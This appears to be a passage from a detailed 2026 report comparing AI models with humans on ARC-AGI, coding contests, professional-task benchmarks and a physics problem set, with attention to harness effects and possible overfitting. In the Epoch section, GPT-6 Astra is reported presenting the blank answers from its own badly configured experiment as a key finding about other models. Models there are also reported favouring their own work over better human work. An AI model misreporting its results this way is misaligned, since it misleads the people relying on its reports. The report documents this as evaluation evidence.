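OpenAI also returned to the AtCoder finals and won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score. Nobody won the 600,000 yen "Humanity Prevails Award", which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lists for anyone who beat the AI and came first.

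In the algorithm division, where a program must give exact answers quickly, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that lets it use more computation. The two hardest problems took it hours, although it had usually solved every problem in earlier contests within an hour. Minaiev thought OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

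This is the clearest win over the best humans in any of these contests, because the finalists are among the strongest adults in the field and the margin was large. How much it supports the claim about generality depends on what "comparable to GPT-5.6" means. If OpenAI entered essentially the model it was about to release, then a product that people also use for letters and spreadsheets can beat these finalists. But Minaiev's description doesn't rule out a version with extra training on programming, which might also be comparable in overall ability.

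### When specialisation still pays

Small or cheap models gain most from specialised training. After NVIDIA's training, Nano did better on single attempts at the 2025 informatics olympiad than the original Ultra, which activates about 18 times as many weights at a time. A company that answers millions of similar questions, or runs a model on its own modest hardware, could save a lot of money by specialising a small model.

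The case for specialising a strong model is much weaker. The original Ultra scored 45.5% on those problems and its best specialised version scored 59.4%, but the general-purpose GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% without any work by NVIDIA. A team free to use GLM-5.2 would have gained more by switching to it than by training Ultra. Training GLM-5.2 might also have helped, but it would have required a still better model to imitate, or expensive reinforcement learning.

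Specialised systems also go out of date quickly. o3 overtook o1-ioi soon after the 2024 olympiad, and within a year Google replaced its specialised mathematics systems with a general-purpose model that scored higher. By 2026, a product without tools could get full marks. Specialising makes sense for someone who needs a result this year, but the advantage may not last until the next contest.

Specialised software built around a model seems to stay useful for longer than specialised training, at least when attempts can be scored. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an agent that coordinates several companies' general-purpose models, and it came first in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. In NVIDIA's experiments, the benefit depended heavily on how detailed the grader's feedback was. On the 2025 informatics olympiad, where each subtask is scored separately, GenCorrect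 raised Ultra-CC's total from 344 after its first round of attempts to 502 after its fifth. On the 2025 ICPC, where a program either passes or fails, GenCorrect raised the average number of problems solved from 9.0 to 9.6 and stopped helping after the second round.

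## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar tasks

Practice on past problems helps in olympiads even though each year's problems are new. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to make such practice as useless as possible. The first appeared in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and two more have followed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs them. It defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can learn "as efficiently as a human can", and uses the tests to measure how far AI falls short of that.

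### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solutions to others shouldn't help much.

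Scores on the test stayed low for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. This was partly because teams had begun to adjust a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

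In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 75% on ARC-AGI at $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $1,000 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The 400 public training puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic knowledge behind it, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, so developers can legitimately train on them. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of task.

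ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which the designers chose partly to defeat brute-force search (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%.

Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored exactly 98.5%, which suggests that something other than difficulty, such as an ambiguous puzzle, prevents them from getting the last 1.5%.

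### Practice puzzles by the million

ARC Prize doubts that better reasoning explains all of this progress. Its suspicion resembles Karpathy's point about practice problems. A model could generate, solve and check millions of puzzles in the ARC format and train on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, until most hidden puzzles resembled ones it had trained on. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

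The foundation's published evidence for this is thin. ARC puzzles represent each colour by a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't name the benchmark or the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Gemini had clearly learned from ARC material, but it could have learned the code from ordinary web pages, since the puzzles have been public since 2019.

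A result from the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition is better evidence that skill at these puzzles can be narrow. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is almost as high as Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, but a model this small is presumably useless for nearly everything people do with Claude.

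### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. The games wait for each move, so fast reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

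The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To test novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Random play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy opening levels.

The 135 games are split into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a competition in which entries run without internet access. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the developer's servers. It requires developers not to keep the data but acknowledges in its testing policy that some could leak over time.

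The hidden games are designed to use different mechanics from the public ones. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, public puzzles outnumbered hidden ones by about ten to one and gave developers a good idea of what the hidden ones would look like.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try.

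The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people. A typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two.) A model that takes *a* actions scores

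(*h* / *a*)²

on that level, so it gets 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the baseline and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and needs twice as many actions on the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75%.

If the model never finished the fifth level, it would score 10/15, or 67%. A model that beats the baseline earns a limited bonus, which can make up for levels it finished slowly but not for levels it didn't finish. The final score is the average over all the games.

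A score of 100% therefore means roughly that a model finished every level as efficiently as the median person who finished it. This standard is higher than the average tester's performance because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who got stuck on it.

Neither thinking time nor the calculations a model makes between moves affect the score, because ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience of a game a player needs. This favours the models somewhat, since the human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for solving games, but no extra money for using few moves.

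### What each harness remembers

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no higher that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that models often identified what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

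OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score and looked into how the official harness worked. By its account, each turn went roughly as follows:

1. The software sent the model the current state of the game and a record of earlier turns, including any notes that the model had written in its replies.
2. The model reasoned privately, then replied with an action and perhaps some more notes.
3. The software carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
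4. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages.

The model therefore had access to its past actions but not to its reasons for them, unless it had written those reasons down. In a long game, it also lost access to its early moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. The first makes its servers keep the model's private reasoning from every turn and return it to the model on the next turn. The second, compaction, replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. On the public games, these changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text.

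ARC Prize now tests some models in two harnesses, without changing their weights. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory management features, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings with each harness. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

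| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

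The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort setting did. Astra's worst score with the adapter was 34 points higher than its best score without it, and using the adapter cost less at every setting. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens (the units in which models process text).

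The bottom row helps explain why. With effort set to "none", the model should produce little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Much of the benefit at that setting must therefore come from how the adapter handles the record of earlier turns. OpenAI's explanation puts more emphasis on the retained reasoning, which may matter more at higher effort settings.

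With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason privately reasons more in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

The differences between the adapter scores are too small to mean much. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% equals less than one game out of 55, so one or two bad levels could account for it.

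The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 runs in the table cost more, so it apparently made an exception for Astra.

### Whether the adapter counts as tuning

The adapter would be task-specific tuning if it gave Astra help designed for these games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses that gave this kind of help, designed with three public games in mind, and then tried them on other games. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

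The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games, and it raised Astra's average across 55 hidden games to nearly 100%. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer who pays for access to the models can turn these settings on. The human testers could also remember their own recent thinking.

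Chollet draws the line in much the same place. According to Noqta, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

There are still reasons to prefer the Standard score. OpenAI looked for better settings after its models had done badly on this test, and a company that does so only when a score disappoints will end up with a table that makes its models look better than they are. The adapter also makes models harder to compare, because each developer's memory features are different and outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's servers retain. Deciding what to write down is also a useful ability in itself, since any long project eventually produces more information than a model can fit in its context.

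ARC Prize has also changed its position on harnesses. In March it announced that official scores would involve no harness, arguing that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with new tasks. It still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But it has decided to publish scores for both the Standard harness and the adapter, because the first show how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, and the second show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

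On balance, the adapter doesn't look like task-specific tuning. OpenAI tried it on this test to get a better score, but the settings are the ones its customers use every day. The 99.9% is therefore a fair score for Astra's weights together with OpenAI's memory software, but not for the weights alone.

### Scores since September

The *Results* page lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. According to Faisal's report on the foundation's 4 December announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score with the adapter and scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Other companies' models show similar gaps between the two setups.

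| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The *Results* page reports 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is presumably the adapter score, because Fable scored 81.2% with the other harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between the two harnesses.

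The ranking of the models depends on the harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores more than ten points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when both rely on their own notes, but slightly lower when each uses its developer's memory features. Fable 5.2 may be better at writing useful notes. It loses only about 16 points without the adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon loses almost half its score.

The test also has little room left to measure improvement. The five best scores on the *Results* page now lie between 97.5% and 100%. Eight months earlier, no leading model had scored above 0.5%. If each game counts as one question, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.82, above their 0.7 threshold. With the Standard harness, however, the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 still differ clearly.

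### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize compared Astra's play with the human baseline using the run with the adapter at maximum effort. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even after models could finish the games, they would need much more trial and error than people do. It found instead that once a leading model works out how a game functions, it usually needs about as many actions as a person.

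Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and which moves it planned next. One note put the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and the direction it was facing on a single line. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad.

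The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AGI, was impressed by the shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it vindication of his view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. The games can't show this, because their rules are simple enough to write down completely.

### How unfamiliar the games were

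Although the hidden games were new to Astra, OpenAI already knew their format. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025 and all 25 public ones by March 2026, which gave developers months to build practice games of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 therefore belongs in the middle row of the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, among tests that are new but of a kind the developer could guess.

Claude Opus 5 raised this suspicion in July, when it scored almost four times as high as any earlier model on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that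 combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being much weaker overall. Both readings fit the evidence, because a model can practice on similar games and also improve more broadly. Ning himself later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness generally. Finding out how much of the gain was broad would require tests on many more unfamiliar games, and the same is true of Astra.

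ARC Prize tries to detect overfitting by comparing each model's scores on the public and semi-private games, but it has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize describes them as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better. Until ARC Prize clarifies which set is harder, a gap between the two scores is hard to interpret.

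A model can evidently be very good at the puzzles in the first two ARC-AGI tests without being able to explore an unknown game. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The *Results* page doesn't list which harness ARC Prize used, and better memory might have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score.

### Systems built for the test

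The 2026 competition shows how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. Competitors had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so they couldn't use models like Astra. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams scored above 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The system used an open model, compressed to fit the hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tested its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which it could consult after the model's working memory filled up. Frieder did not train the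 model on the test games, and credits the result to many separate design choices.

ARC Prize would call this domain-specific overfitting, because Frieder built the system to play games of this kind. Its score is still higher than Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, although the hidden games and the conditions were different. A system can therefore score in the seventies on ARC-AGI-3 without being general, if it is well engineered around a capable open model.

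Astra's result is stronger evidence of generality because its best score is well above those of the specialised systems, and the same weights also lead on very hard mathematics and on turning software flaws into attacks. A system built only for grid games would be unlikely to lead in either area.

### ARC Prize's reasons for not calling it AGI

ARC Prize had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system was AGI. It called Astra's result meaningful progress and a step change in what leading models can do, but Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

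The foundation's main reason is that the games leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Real work is often unpredictable, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Having a definite way to win also makes games like these well suited to reinforcement learning. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

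The test is also much narrower than the definition, which covers every skill that people can learn. It measures how quickly a player can work out small games on a grid. Astra has matched typical people at this, which is much more than any system could do a year earlier, but the result doesn't show whether Astra could learn a trade or a new science as quickly as a person can.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas, which the foundation calls the "invention gap". This could change the series considerably, because ARC Prize has so far admitted only tasks that untrained people could solve, and many people rarely have to invent anything. If ordinary people can't pass ARC-AGI-4, a model's failure on it will not show that the model learns less efficiently than they do.

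## Comparisons with skilled people and with real work

ARC Prize compared Astra with the median person who finished a level, and AtCoder had OpenAI's system compete against champions. Few benchmarks have human scores as well documented as these, and some have none. "Better than the best humans" can therefore mean something different in each row of a score table.

### How researchers measure human performance

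To make a human baseline, researchers recruit people, give them some or all of the questions and average their scores. The average depends on how well the participants know the subject, what they earn for a right answer, how long they have and which tools they can use.

GPQA shows how much human scores depend on who takes the test. Rein and colleagues published this set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. People with a doctorate in a question's field, or working towards one, scored 65%. Equally well-trained people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

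GPQA Diamond, the version in current score tables, keeps only questions that the experts generally answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because the original experts' answers helped determine which questions were kept, their score on this subset is too high to be a fair baseline. In 2024, OpenAI recruited a new group of people with doctorates, who scored 69.7%. The models in OpenAI's September table all scored above 92%, far ahead of a typical specialist. Nobody has measured what the best specialist in each subfield would score.

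Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but the paper that introduced it gives scores only for models, not for people. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, which is almost certainly more than any one person could, since a linguist who wrote one question might not understand most of the others. A panel with the right specialist for every question might do much better than 65%, though probably not 100%, because the exam's makers estimated that experts would dispute roughly 15% of the answers.

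Poor human baselines were common when language models first outscored people on benchmarks. Tedeschi and colleagues, who described the crowdworkers behind the SuperGLUE baseline in a 2023 paper, found that people often answered only a small sample of the questions, while the systems answered them all. Many papers didn't report who the people were or how much they were paid. Errors in some answer keys also favoured the systems, which could learn to reproduce them.

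Those systems are obsolete, but Wei and colleagues still found weaknesses when they reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025. They proposed a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. It includes how researchers chose participants, whether people and models got the same questions and instructions, and how uncertain the human score is. Evaluators now also have to make sure participants don't use chatbots to answer.

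### One champion or several

Suppose a lawyer, a mathematician and a physician all take the same three exams, with these invented scores:

| | Law | Mathematics | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 95 | 30 | 45 | 57 |
| Mathematician | 40 | 96 | 35 | 57 |
| Physician | 50 | 45 | 94 | 63 |
| Average of the three | 62 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Best in each exam | 95 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Model | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

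The model beats the group average on every exam and has a higher overall average than any of the three people. But it scores at least 24 points below the specialist on every exam. A model that beat all three specialists would do something no single person could do.

The group average also depends on the mix of people, so the model can win or lose an exam with the same answers. If two more lawyers with the same scores joined, the average in law would rise to 75 and the model would lose that exam. In mathematics, the average would fall to 46 and the model would win by 24 points instead of 13.

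A champion's score usually includes some luck. If 100 equally able people take a test, and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the top score will average 12 or 13 points above what they would normally get. Testing the winner again gives a fairer measure of their ability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, which models play by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty, so that setting is nearly saturated. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. In the game's 2026 sequel, which models know less about, Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top players. Reporting only the base difficulty could make Astra look as good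 as the best humans, although it is far behind them at the hardest difficulty.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Even a good human baseline only shows how people and models compare on a test. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead take their tasks from paid work, and evaluators judge whether the model's work is as good as a professional's.

GDPval came out in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task had taken about seven hours. Each task comes with instructions and any necessary files, and usually calls for something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals compare the model's version with the human one without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch, won or tied just under half of the comparisons.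 In December 2025, OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

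When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5% (Import AI, 2026). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result thus rose from 6 projects to 38. Import AI and The Decoder give 16.1% for Fable 5.

Some of this increase may come from a better set-up. The newer agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If Fable 5 always used its full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average price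 of a project. Its actual spending was presumably lower, but this estimate also leaves out the cost of separating the good results from the bad.

None of this makes the set-up specific to one project, although the Center for AI Safety says the reviewing agent was especially useful for this benchmark. A second human professional wouldn't score 100% either, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the first professional's work.

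### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both public, and developers know about them. Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. Ho tried this in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

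The organisation then built a larger set, called the Epoch Automation Reports. The first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- investigating AI data centres
- planning research

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. People graded the work against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% was intended to mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

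Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor on one kind of work, analysing a data centre.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anyone using a single number to measure general capability would expect similar work from both. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model also improved by 17 points in a few weeks, while OpenAI's did not improve.

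The set is small, however. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied by about 25 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would probably not be pure chance, but the true gap could be from about 2 to 32 points.

In the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to reason, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher might make the same mistake in the settings, but a good one would be suspicious of so many blank answers.

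Fable 5.1 made a less technical mistake in graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed so much information into a chart that readers would struggle to find the point. Epoch's human designer made a simple, clean chart from the same assignment. In general, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment.

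According to Hong, models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference makes it harder for a model to correct itself and is a good reason to have people do the grading.

A score of 82% doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and missing the harder ones, such as turning it into a workable experiment. But failed work can still be useful. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. If checking a model's draft takes three hours and fixing it takes four, the draft saves three hours. If fixing it takes eight, using the draft takes an hour longer than writing the report from scratch.

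The study also understates what models can do at Epoch, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If solved tasks are removed, the remaining ones will always look hard, as happens with indexes that retire saturated benchmarks. The tasks also come from one research organisation with demanding standards, and a company that needs routine reports might accept much of the work that Epoch would send back.

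### Fifty unpublished physics problems

GPT-6 Astra did far better on another set of tasks from expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to produce a new answer.

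One problem is based on a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, but asks about four dimensions. A solver would normally find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where ordinary methods break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would need several days without AI.

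They tested commercial models in widely available harnesses, without hints, once with web search and once without it.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. That problem required an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of some terms in the question.

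Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors checked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. Astra was therefore more reliable on those problems than the people who set them. But people are most likely to recheck an answer when a strong model gives a different one, so an error that Astra also made would probably have gone unnoticed.

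The result is strong evidence that Astra can do this kind of calculation. If the problems were a random sample of such calculations, one could be 95% confident that Astra fails on fewer than about 9% of them. The sample wasn't quite random, since the organisers invited people they knew, and some fields produce checkable problems more easily than others. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that information about the answers leaked.

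Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents calculate as well as world experts, even in specialised areas. However, no physicists sat the test, so the agents were compared with the contributors' solutions and estimates of how long other people would take. As with Humanity's Last Exam, no single person could have attempted most of the problems, so Astra's breadth exceeds any individual's.

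The result is weaker evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar things. It solved 46 problems without web search, although many required detailed formulas from the literature. Astra had evidently memorised a great deal of physics, as Chandra and colleagues also conclude. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends an existing result. Contributors kept their important unsolved problems for their own papers.

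### Why the results differ so much

The best results in these four trials range from 15.8% to 98%, although all the tasks come from skilled work.

| Trial | What counts as success | Best result given here | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as a professional's work | 70.9% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
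| Epoch's own work | Meeting every requirement for staff | 82% of requirements, no task passed | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| TheoPhysEval | The right final answer | 98% | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |

The studies also tested different models, but that explains only part of the spread. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval and automated 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both trials compare a model's work with a professional's, so the choice of tasks is the most likely reason for most of the gap. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing the kind of documents that language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, videos and music, which require a model to operate specialised software and to see or hear whether the result is good.

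Evaluators disagree about which work to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where the most capable models pay for themselves, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy, and they left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. Their benchmark is useful for tracking the most advanced models, but it gives little evidence of how much ordinary office work AI could do.

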